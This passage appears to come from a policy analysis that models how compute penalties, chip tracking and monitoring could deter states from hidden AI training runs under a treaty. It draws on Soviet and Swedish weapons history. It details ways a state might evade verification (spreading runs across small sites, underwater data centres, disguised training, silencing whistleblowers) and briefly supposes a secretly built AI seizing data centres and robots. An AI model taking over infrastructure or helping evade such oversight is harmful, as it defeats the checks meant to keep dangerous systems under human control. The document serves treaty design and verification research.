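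Secrecy lowered the quality of the work. Scientists passed through four levels of clearance, and Smithson describes newcomers under orders not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Former staff told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that people falsified results to avoid punishment for slow progress, according to *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), the Arms Control Association's review of the book. The review adds that many facilities could not pass on practical know-how, mainly because the leadership wanted to protect the secret.

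No one can turn this into a value of k. The obvious baseline, the American programme, was legal until President Nixon closed it in 1969, and its scientists could talk more freely. But low priority and poor coordination had weakened it, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose view is summarised in a review from ISSF, an online forum for security scholars. Central planning and political interference also damaged Soviet science, so secrecy explains only part of the loss.

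The ISSF review cites Soviet production of "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague agents. But the program had expanded mainly to make better weapons through genetic engineering, and Leitenberg finds that the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains. Soviet delivery systems could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Secrecy seems to have harmed invention much more than production. If the same holds for AI, secrecy would do less harm to a hidden run that repeats a known method at larger scale than to one that depends on new ideas.

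The decision had more to do with research funding than with national survival. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West and saw weapons as the way to get money for it. He is quoted as saying that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate.

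The other motive was fear of an American programme that no longer existed. Soviet security officers told the scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, and Zilinskas thinks exaggerated intelligence probably helped win over doubters on the General Staff. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence had argued that biological weapons did not work well and that a growing nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. Under Leonid Brezhnev, however, the political leadership left most decisions about weapons and military spending to the armed forces. Very few officers were cleared to know about the programme, so secrecy protected it from domestic critics as well as foreign spies.

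V depends on what a government believes about its rivals. The Soviet Union valued the forbidden weapon partly because it doubted that the other side had given it up. In an AI agreement, monitoring that convinces each government that the other is complying could reduce the amount it would pay to cheat, even if the monitoring leaves k unchanged.

### Why Sweden stopped

Sweden had the scientists and the uranium for a nuclear weapon, and its defence research agency judged in 1955 that the country could build one if it had plutonium. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a plan for 100 small weapons to use against an invading army. The planning was secret until 1954, when the commander-in-chief argued for the bomb in public and started a national debate. Sweden gave up the option in 1968 by signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

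The cost of research did not decide the matter. In 1958 the agency prepared two programmes for parliament to choose between. According to Jonter's earlier study, a programme to design a weapon needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor up to 1965, while one limited to protection against nuclear attack needed 283 people and 100 million kronor. Parliament chose protection, which saved only about 20 million kronor. An arsenal would also have needed reactors and factories, and other parts of the state wanted the money these would cost.

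Sweden's army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear funds, and the air force worried about losing its new fighter aircraft. The United States also sold enriched uranium cheaply to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This made Sweden's own type of reactor, which could have supplied a weapons programme, too expensive for civilian power. Swedish commanders came to believe that American nuclear weapons would protect their country anyway. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965.

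In the decision rule, U, the value of complying, rose while V fell. The gap between them narrowed until ordinary costs mattered.

Sweden's choice is weaker evidence about secrecy, because no treaty banned its programme before 1968. The closest it came to facing a price for avoiding foreign control was over heavy water, which its reactors needed. In the mid-1950s Norway charged 1 million kronor a ton, and a Swedish plant would have charged 1.5 million. Expert advisers had favoured domestic production because Norway might refuse to supply enough, but the head of the bomb study recommended importing because it was far cheaper. The planners were divided even though the penalty was only a factor of 1.5. Sweden never built the full-scale plant, but the penalty didn't clearly decide that outcome, because Sweden later switched to reactors that needed no heavy water.

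In *Sweden Without the Bomb*, Cole (1994) contrasts Sweden, which was content with the existing international order, with revolutionary states that want to overturn it. The distinction fits Sweden and Iraq, and it suggests that a government's aims predict its tolerance for cost better than its wealth does. Sweden was richer than Iraq by most measures, but a lower cost was enough to make it stop pursuing nuclear weapons.

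### Why the known cases may mislead

Iraq and the Soviet Union are well known because they went ahead with their secret programmes. A government that costed one and dropped the idea might leave only a few memos in a closed archive. Jonter could study Sweden's calculations only because the country's nuclear regulator commissioned a history decades later to show international inspectors that the work had ended. Few governments volunteer such a record. Roughly 30 states have at least explored nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 20 that stopped would have continued if secrecy had cost nothing.

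The record also omits any programme that stayed hidden, which would bias it in the other direction. Soviet documents on the 1971 decision remain classified, and much of what historians know comes from people who defected or who talked after the state collapsed. The cases can therefore show that some governments accept large penalties, but we can't use them to estimate what share would.

A stronger reason for doubt is that secrecy made these programmes slower and less competent, as well as more expensive. Iraq worked for a decade without building a bomb, and the Soviet programme spent nearly two decades on engineered pathogens without adding one to its stockpile. A government planning a hidden training run should expect similar problems. Its engineers could not consult outside experts, and a model finished years late may be worth little.

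In the decision rule, this lowers V. The invented state valued the hidden model at 200 times the cost of an open run and compliance at 50 times. If isolation and delay destroyed half of the model's value, the state would still accept up to a fiftyfold penalty if it faced no risk of detection. A tenfold penalty could stop it only if the loss reached 70%. Both historical programmes fell short of their main goal by more than that, but their leaders do not seem to have foreseen it, and a government cannot be deterred by a loss it does not predict.

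Government programmes also have domestic rivals for funds, as the Swedish armed services showed. How much this matters depends on who can object. Sweden had competing services, a divided governing party and newspapers that published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. The Soviet programme faced a few sceptical officers and lost no money to them. Democracies can shut out objectors too. Congress funded the Manhattan Project although only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. A hidden AI run, however, would compete for chips as well as money. Companies and ministries that expected to use those chips would notice the shortage even if they never saw the budget.

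### Rich states and poor ones

The argument about budgets applies mostly to two countries. For governments with smaller budgets, the penalty can determine whether they can attempt a run at all. Britain spends about $80 billion a year on defence, so the $30 billion run at k = 10 would take more than a third of one year's budget. A state that spends $10 billion a year would need three years of its defence budget for the same run, and more than half a year's even at k = 2.

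Defence budgets are an imperfect guide, because some small states have sovereign wealth funds that could cover $30 billion more easily than much larger countries could. Poor states also sometimes make extreme sacrifices. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said in 1965 that Pakistanis would "eat grass" if necessary to match an Indian bomb, and Pakistan tested its own in 1998. But Pakistan could build much of what it needed over three decades. A small state cannot manufacture advanced AI chips, so it may not get enough of them even if it is willing to pay.

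The United States and China, by contrast, have the money and industry to absorb a tenfold compute penalty, and they would also lead the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The penalty is therefore a weaker deterrent for the treaty's own leaders than for the states whose hidden runs would probably be smallest. Baker and colleagues accordingly ask for verification methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance", which rules out relying on the penalty alone.

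### Companies under government protection

A government that wants a forbidden model can ask a company to train it instead of using a state laboratory, and the company may then largely ignore the compute penalty. DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government covered it against losses. A contractor on such terms has no financial reason to care whether a job takes twice or ten times as much computing.

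The invented company in the first worked example tolerated a penalty of up to 3 − 16q on its own. If its government pays 90% of the compute bill, the limit becomes 30 − 160q, so with no risk of detection the company would accept a penalty of up to 30 rather than 3.

| Help from the government | Largest penalty accepted with no risk of detection | Detection probability that deters the company at k = 1 |
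|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12.5% |
| Pays 90% of the compute | 30 | 18% |
| Pays 90% of the compute and removes all losses from discovery | 30 | 48% |

The subsidy stops the compute penalty from deterring the company, but the company still fears discovery. Legal immunity and compensation remove much of that fear. With the subsidy and these protections, deterring the company requires almost the same detection probability as deterring the hypothetical state, for which it was about 50%.

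Protection can also make discovery less likely. An employee who reports an illegal run at an ordinary company can go to a regulator or a journalist. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers as one of their six layers of verification, but recognise that a state may suppress them. Biopreparat was an extreme case. Its sales of medicines at home and abroad gave many of its facilities commercial cover, while the Ministry of Defence paid for the weapons work and the KGB watched the staff. About 30,000 of its employees worked on the programme, but no senior scientist defected until 1989.

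Sweden had a milder arrangement, in which AB Atomenergi, a company under government control from its foundation in 1947, developed civilian nuclear power in a form that could also supply a weapons programme. Most of its work was legal and useful whatever parliament decided about the bomb. A government could similarly subsidise an AI company's data centres for ordinary economic reasons and later ask the company for something else. Such subsidies lower the cost of a hidden run before anyone has decided to attempt one.

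A government can waive its own fines against a company, but foreign customers may still leave and foreign courts may still seize the company's assets. A developer that earns much of its revenue abroad would therefore demand more compensation than one that sells mainly at home or to the state. The government of such a developer may have to replace all the foreign revenue it loses, which could cost far more than the extra compute.

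## The view that a penalty limits what a hidden programme can build

A government willing to spend any amount on secrecy still has to train its model on the chips it has managed to hide. If it has S hidden chips and faces a compute penalty of k, those chips do as much useful work as S/k chips in an open data centre. At k = 5, a million hidden chips do the work of 200,000 open ones. The government may cheat anyway, but it gets a weaker model than it would have without the penalty, or waits longer for the same one.

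If the stock of chips is fixed, the state runs all of them whatever the penalty k is. In the decision rule, a higher k then hardly changes the state's bill but lowers V, the value of the model. This can strengthen deterrence much more than a higher bill. For the invented state in the first section, multiplying the compute bill by ten lowered the detection probability needed for deterrence by only three points, from about 50%. If a tenfold penalty instead halved the value of the model, from 200 times the cost of an open run to 100 times, a probability of about 25% would be enough. If the model were worth less than 51 times that cost, the state would comply without any monitoring.

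### Why money does not buy more hidden chips

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. A cheating state would then depend mainly on chips it had hidden before the tracking began. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, but only "if they have the chips to begin with", so they recommend tracking chips instead of data centres.

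Nobody knows how many chips are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch worked from public sources, so inspectors with access to sales records could probably trace more of the chips.

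### Plan A's estimates of hidden compute

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate how many chips China could hide from an agreement. Its *AI 2040* (released 9 July; Axios, *First look*, 2026) sets out Plan A, a scenario that the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China move almost all AI chips to sites that both can audit, and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert) until 2040.

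The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80% interval, and the group assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

Readers of the plan have quoted two figures for the number of chips, which measure different things. The larger, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is the group's median estimate of what China could divert, before allowing for later detection. The smaller, about 500,000, is the stock China has in a branch of the story where it cheats. In its replies to readers, the AI Futures Project says the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The median is therefore 0.75% of the world's compute and the story's figure is 0.25%, both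 within the interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the hidden share as 1.5%, near the top of the interval.

The top of the interval may be too low if enforcement is worse than the plan assumes. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.4% is about 280,000, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from inspectors, but a state that wanted to hide chips could start with those.

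China could not easily offset a penalty on a stock of this size by spending more. To offset a fivefold penalty on 1.5 million chips, it would need another six million. At $25,000 each, these would cost $150 billion, which a large state could afford over several years. But the total of 7.5 million chips would be almost 4% of the scenario's world supply, well above the 1.4% at the top of the interval. Offsetting even a twofold penalty would require 1.5% of world supply, which is also above the interval.

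### What the hidden stock could train

The speed assumed earlier for an H100 in training, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, is about 40% of its peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴. Over 180 days at that rate, 1.5 million chips would perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Dividing by k gives the useful training that remains after the penalty.

| Compute penalty k | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
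|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2 | 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 | 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With the larger stock and a tenfold penalty, the run is still nine times California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 14 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. The penalty would have to be 92-fold to keep the run below California's threshold, and more than 9,000-fold to keep it below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit drafted by Scher and colleagues. A tenfold penalty could hold a 180-day run under 10²⁶ FLOP only if the state had hidden no more than about 160,000 chips, so for thresholds like these, finding hidden chips matters far more than slowing them down.

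The figures in the table are upper limits because they assume that every chip is used for one training run for six months. A real programme would also need chips to test ideas and to run the finished model.

The hidden run looks much smaller when compared with what others could train openly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents. That is 18 times the median hidden stock, and a tenfold penalty would widen the gap in useful capacity to 180 times. In Plan A's world, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, so the declared sector has 67 times the hidden programme's capacity before the penalty and 670 times at k = 10.

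### A fixed danger level or a moving frontier

Whether the penalty reduces the danger depends on which of these comparisons matters. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a new pathogen, a state needs only enough compute to reach that level, even if others have hundreds of times more. A tenfold penalty on 1.5 million chips would probably delay such a state without stopping it. But if the state wants military superiority, it has to keep pace with the declared projects, and a penalty that leaves it further behind makes cheating less useful.

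One of the Plan A writers applied this distinction to the proposal, replying to a reader that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while declared AI kept advancing, but might gain an advantage if the world shut down AI development altogether. By 2040, ten years after such a shutdown, better algorithms might have made the same chips ten or a hundred times as productive, and no declared sector would be ahead of the hidden project. With k = 10, the 100,000 chips would do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful training in 180 days. That would be insignificant compared with Plan A's declared sector, but 60 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

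The reader disagreed, arguing that a shutdown would also deprive the hidden project of infrastructure its model could use. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could try to take over huge data centres and a large robot workforce. Without them, it would have to build its own factories, which other countries would see and could bomb. This is a good reason to doubt that a hidden lead would quickly bring military dominance, but it is less reassuring about pathogens or cyberattacks, which need much less industry.

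According to Astral Codex Ten, the declared projects in Plan A pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and stay there for years while researchers work on safety. They may keep adding chips, but their most capable model does not improve. During the pause, the hidden programme again only has to pass a fixed level to have the most capable model in the world.

The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would probably take too long. In a reply below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group gives such a project about a 10% chance of matching top experts before 2040 without detection, and gives the agreement about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then. The hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the agreement. If that figure counts chips at full efficiency, a fivefold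 penalty would reduce it to 1/150.

Another reader asked why China should need more than a decade to build superintelligence when the agreement stops companies only about a year short of it. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress, and that in this branch China has 500,000 H100-equivalents against 200 million. If half of the 200 million are used for research, the hidden project has 1/200 of that research compute. The reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, roughly 14 years after the pause. In this story, then, a 200-fold disadvantage makes the work take about 14 times as long, which is close to the square root of 200. If the same relation held for the compute penalty, k = 10 would roughly triple the delay and k = 2 would add about 40%. One storyline is weak evidence for this rule, but even five extra years could mean that the leader who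 decided to cheat leaves power before the project is finished.

### How an agreement lengthens the useful training time

Part of the penalty disappears if the state can train for longer. Rahman derives the time limits mentioned earlier from the speed at which technology and budgets improve:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A run that lasts T years and ends on a given date uses the chips, algorithms and budget of T years earlier. Its result is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g = g_H + g_S + g_I, and is largest when T = 1/g.

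Today, computing power per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency threefold and spending on frontier training 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors add up to 2.67, so T, the reciprocal of that sum, is 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, these would grow by only 6%, 50% and 3% a year. The sum then falls to 0.49 and T rises to 740 days, or about two years.

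The longer run yields 5.4 times as much computing from the same chips, enough to offset all of a fivefold penalty and about half of a tenfold one. Over 740 days, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP without a penalty and 3.8 × 10²⁷ with a tenfold penalty (k = 10). But declared projects could also use the extra time, so a state trying to keep pace with them would gain much less from the longer run than one aiming at a fixed level.

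Rahman says the slower growth rates may be generous to the evader. But the treaty aims to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely. If it succeeded and budgets also stopped growing, the formula would set no limit on the length of a run.

Hardware failures would still limit how long a hidden programme could run. A reader of Plan A pointed out that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. Rahman cites a similar rate from Meta's work on its Llama 3.1-405B model. Meta counted 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one for every six years of a chip's running time, though technicians can repair many such faults. A hidden programme that needs more than a decade may have few of its original chips left at the end and no legal way to replace them.

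### Algorithms that leak

The argument from a fixed stock assumes that a lack of chips limits the hidden programme. But better algorithms let the same chips do more, and a state can copy an algorithm without moving hardware. Plan A makes copying easy because it requires AI companies to publish their research. *AI 2040* imagines a breakthrough that lets models learn on the job from little data, and admits that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any hidden project.

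One can use Rahman's growth rates to estimate how soon published algorithms would make up for the penalty if the hidden programme could use all of them.

| Compute penalty k | Algorithms improve threefold a year, as now | Algorithms improve by 50% a year, as under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |

The penalty therefore delays a hidden programme from reaching a fixed level of danger by a few years at most, and slowing algorithmic research lengthens that delay. For a state trying to keep pace with declared projects, an algorithm that everyone can use changes little, because those projects improve too.

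Algorithms that the agreement bans are a bigger problem. Under Plan A, companies publish a new technique first, and governments then decide whether anyone may use it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a growing collection of published but forbidden techniques would let a defector gain a large advantage almost at once. The hidden project would be using techniques that the declared projects had to avoid, and a few of these could more than offset the whole penalty.

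The AI Futures Project replies that it chose to advance AI mainly through larger declared computing, and to hold back algorithmic research, because algorithms spread to hidden projects and chips do not. It also wants regulators to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as those that work only at very large scale. A member of the group says that sudden breakthroughs needing little compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This record is reassuring about human researchers, but it is a weaker guide to a decade in which, under the plan, millions of AI systems as able as top experts would be at work, even with governments restricting what they may research.

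### Chips made in secret

A state that secretly made its own chips would no longer have a fixed stock. Plan A relies on auditors in the known factories, which Astral Codex Ten considers easy to arrange because few companies can make AI chips. Those auditors would not find an undeclared factory, though. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no one could build a covert factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years.

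China's difficulties with open production support this view. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and suggests the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. A reader of Plan A cited a Reuters report that a Chinese team had completed a prototype of the most advanced type of chip-printing machine in 2025. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. China began this work in about 2019, so the reader estimated that such a machine takes nearly a decade to develop, even with former ASML engineers and state support.

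A secret factory with a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would still produce up to 0.4% as much as Nvidia each year. Over several years, its output could rival the lower estimates of the hidden stock, so an agreement meant to last for decades has to account for such factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert factories to become feasible if a dangerous model can be built with much less compute. But by then a state could do the same damage with a small cluster of older chips, which would be much easier to hide than a factory.

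## The view that verification deters mainly through detection

A government that can afford a fivefold compute penalty still needs more chips or more time, and usually more buildings, electricity, purchases and staff as well. Each addition gives inspectors, informants and foreign intelligence agencies another chance to notice the violation. On this view, the penalty deters a state mainly by raising q, the probability that others discover the violation in time to respond, and much less by raising the state's financial costs.

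For the invented state in the first section, each unit added to k lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence by only a third of a percentage point. If the same unit also brought enough extra sites and staff to raise the actual detection probability by ten percentage points, its effect on deterrence would be about 30 times as large.

### How extra computing becomes extra exposure

Some traces, such as power draw, grow in proportion to k. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts. An evader that used five times as many chips to offset a fivefold penalty would need about 650 megawatts. But chips' computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so three and a half years of progress would cancel the fivefold increase in power.

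Staff numbers grow too, though probably not fivefold. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A penalty is likely to add most to that group, because the same researchers can plan a larger run. Baker and colleagues warn that AI tools could reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would make builders and technicians a larger share of the people able to report a violation.

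Suppose a hidden programme has n sites, each with the same chance r of discovery during the run. If the risks are independent, all the sites stay hidden with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance that others find at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Rahman modelled a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 34 small sites. If the chance of discovering each site (r) were 0.5%, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of discovering the programme would be about 16%. With five times as many sites, it would be 57%. A hypothetical state that is deterred only by a chance of about 50% or more would be deterred from the larger programme but not the smaller one.

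### A rule that adds more sites than cost

A change in registration rules could force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Existing and proposed rules define a cluster of chips by its computing speed. Rahman suggests that governments also register any cluster whose chips have more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). The largest model that fits on one unregistered site would then shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about 50% more, roughly $46 million instead of $31 million.

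An earlier summary of the research gave a higher cost for the same number of sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, put the increase at nearly double.

Neither cost would matter much to a large state. Even if the memory limit added two to k, the extra cost would lower the detection probability needed to deter the hypothetical state by less than one percentage point. In the example above, the extra sites would raise the actual probability of detection by about 40 points.

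The next table applies the formula to Rahman's estimates of the number of sites, again with invented values of r.

| Hidden run | Sites | Chance of discovery at r = 0.1% | Chance of discovery at r = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 3% | 16% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, with the memory limit | about 170 | 16% | 57% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 99% | almost 100% |

Exposure therefore strongly deters the largest runs but hardly deters a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because a run of that size needs only two sites. The proposed memory limit would not help there either, since each site in Rahman's cheapest arrangements for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP is already within it.

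### Why the risks are not independent

Hidden sites in the same country share leaders and a security service, and often suppliers, so their risks of discovery are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the security service is good enough to keep every site hidden, and that otherwise r, the risk of discovery per site, is 1%. The average risk per site is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 170 sites is discovered is 41%, compared with 57% if the risks were independent, and no number of sites can raise it above 50%. A treaty drafter who assumes independence will overestimate the chance of detection most for the states that control information best.

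Rahman also points out that physical evidence from a single site may expose the rest of the operation. Avoiding one kind of monitoring may also lead to detection by another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built under the sea to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, and their employees could report the contract.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state willing to accept a large extra cost and a long delay could plausibly build one, and others would struggle to find it once it was running. They would be much more likely to notice its construction or maintenance if their satellites watched fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, which the state's extra spending would not hide.

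However, finding a site does not prove a violation. MIRI's post notes that the owner of a small cluster could deny any wrongdoing, and Rahman doubts that a regulator could always prove the cluster belonged to a larger run. The r in the formula should therefore be the chance that somebody finds a site and recognises what it is for, which may be much lower than the chance of finding it.

### More time under observation

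An evader can avoid adding sites by training for longer, but then each site has to stay hidden for longer. If every site has a constant small risk h of discovery each month, and the programme uses M site-months in total, the chance of discovery is

1 − e^(−hM)

A given amount of computing takes the same number of site-months whether the evader uses many sites briefly or a few sites for years. A compute penalty multiplies that number. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each month, which is an invented figure. A run that would take 100 site-months without a penalty then has about a 10% chance of being discovered. A fivefold penalty raises that chance to 39%, and a tenfold penalty raises it to 63%.

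Treating the risk as constant is a simplification. An evader runs some risks only once per site, when it buys and installs the chips, which favours fewer sites and a longer run. The risk from whistleblowers and investigators grows over time, which favours a shorter run. Rahman expects some evaders, including those with the most capable models, to choose long runs.

Shavit calculated how many random inspections of chips in declared data centres would catch a forbidden run. In this design, software on each chip occasionally records part of the model in its memory, and inspectors later check a sample of chips. Spreading the run over a longer period raises the evader's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors then sample each chip more often.

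Larger runs are easier to catch because they leave evidence on more chips. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors need about 3,000 inspections a year for a 90% chance of detecting a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Slow runs are also easier to catch. At k = 5, a run occupies five times as many chip-days, so inspectors would need only about a fifth as many checks. Shavit's method does not cover chips that inspectors do not know about.

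Power meters give a similar result. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that the disguises that hampered its detector either slowed training or made the model learn less from it. The detector falsely flags a data centre doing only its declared work in 1% of observation periods, and it flags even the best-disguised runs several times as often. Waiting for a single alarm would be useless, because about 63% of innocent data centres would have set one off after 100 independent periods. The paper therefore tests whether a data centre produces more alarms than chance would explain. After a day of monitoring, one version of this test had wrongly flagged two of 2,000 simulated innocent runs. With enough time it should also catch the best-disguised runs, and an evader that slows its training gives the monitor more time.

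### Why the same measures work less well against states

Rahman rated six measures against hidden runs, separately for private evaders and for states, using personal judgement rather than tests.

| Measure | Against a private evader | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
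| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

No measure in the table rates high against a state. Rahman recommends using the last four measures together and rejects the first two. Rahman rejects bandwidth caps, one of those two, because they would harm ordinary users too much.

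Of the recommended measures, whistleblower programmes lose the most effectiveness when the target is a state rather than a company. They are cheap and well tested against companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Baker and colleagues report that it awarded about $600 million in 2023. But a programme run by one government cannot easily reach or protect people inside another government's secret project. The government running the project can watch its staff on video, compromise their computers and block their messages. It can also choose a small group of loyal people and tell each of them very little.

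Baker and colleagues suggest some remedies. A state could agree to send all relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the other side secures. If every visit lasted equally long, the state's own security service could not tell who had talked. Other governments could also offer asylum. Baker and colleagues are still unsure that this would overcome a major effort to enforce secrecy.

Insiders do sometimes defect and reveal hidden weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. Investigators learned of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). A treaty cannot rely on such defections, and it is hard to assign them a value of r.

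Financial records are also more likely to expose a private buyer than a government. Rahman thinks that investigators could easily detect one in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware. A government, however, can classify the purchase. Inspectors depend on leads such as these records because they cannot visit every building. The United States and Russia conducted 18 short-notice inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, random visits would seldom find any of 170 small sites in a large country.

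### Deterring a violation and preventing one

If detection against a state is this unreliable, a treaty needs to know how much of it is enough. Gan answers the question for a pause between two AI powers, one of which starts six months behind. If the follower secretly advances while the leader stays paused, it catches up after 12 months. Those 12 months are the response window, w. Monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average rate of m a month once a violation has begun, so it detects the violation within the window with probability

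1 − e^(−mw)

With the payoffs described in the first section, a probability of about 32% that cheating is detected before the deadline removes the gain from it. Monitoring reaches that probability with an average of only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. A system that would usually fail to detect cheating in time can therefore still deter a government that weighs the odds as assumed in the model.

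At that rate, a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the risk or valued the prize more highly than others supposed, would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence depends on what a government expects before it acts, so a rate high enough to deter may still be too low to prevent a government that cheats from succeeding. To hold the chance of success to 10%, m would have to rise to 0.19, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

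The two countries would not agree to that. Each gains 1.5 units from the pause and loses 27m units to monitoring, where m is the monitoring rate, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. With a 12-month window, this rate gives a detection probability of 49%. A voluntary agreement with these payoffs can remove the incentive to cheat, but it cannot make an attempt likely to fail. That may be too little protection if one secret model could cause a catastrophe.

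### How the window closes

Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, for instance to serve customers, and that total compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. This shortens the response window, so monitoring has to become more intensive to give the same 32%.

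| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country. The agreement becomes worth less than that at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in responding to a finding would end cooperation earlier, at month 10.9.

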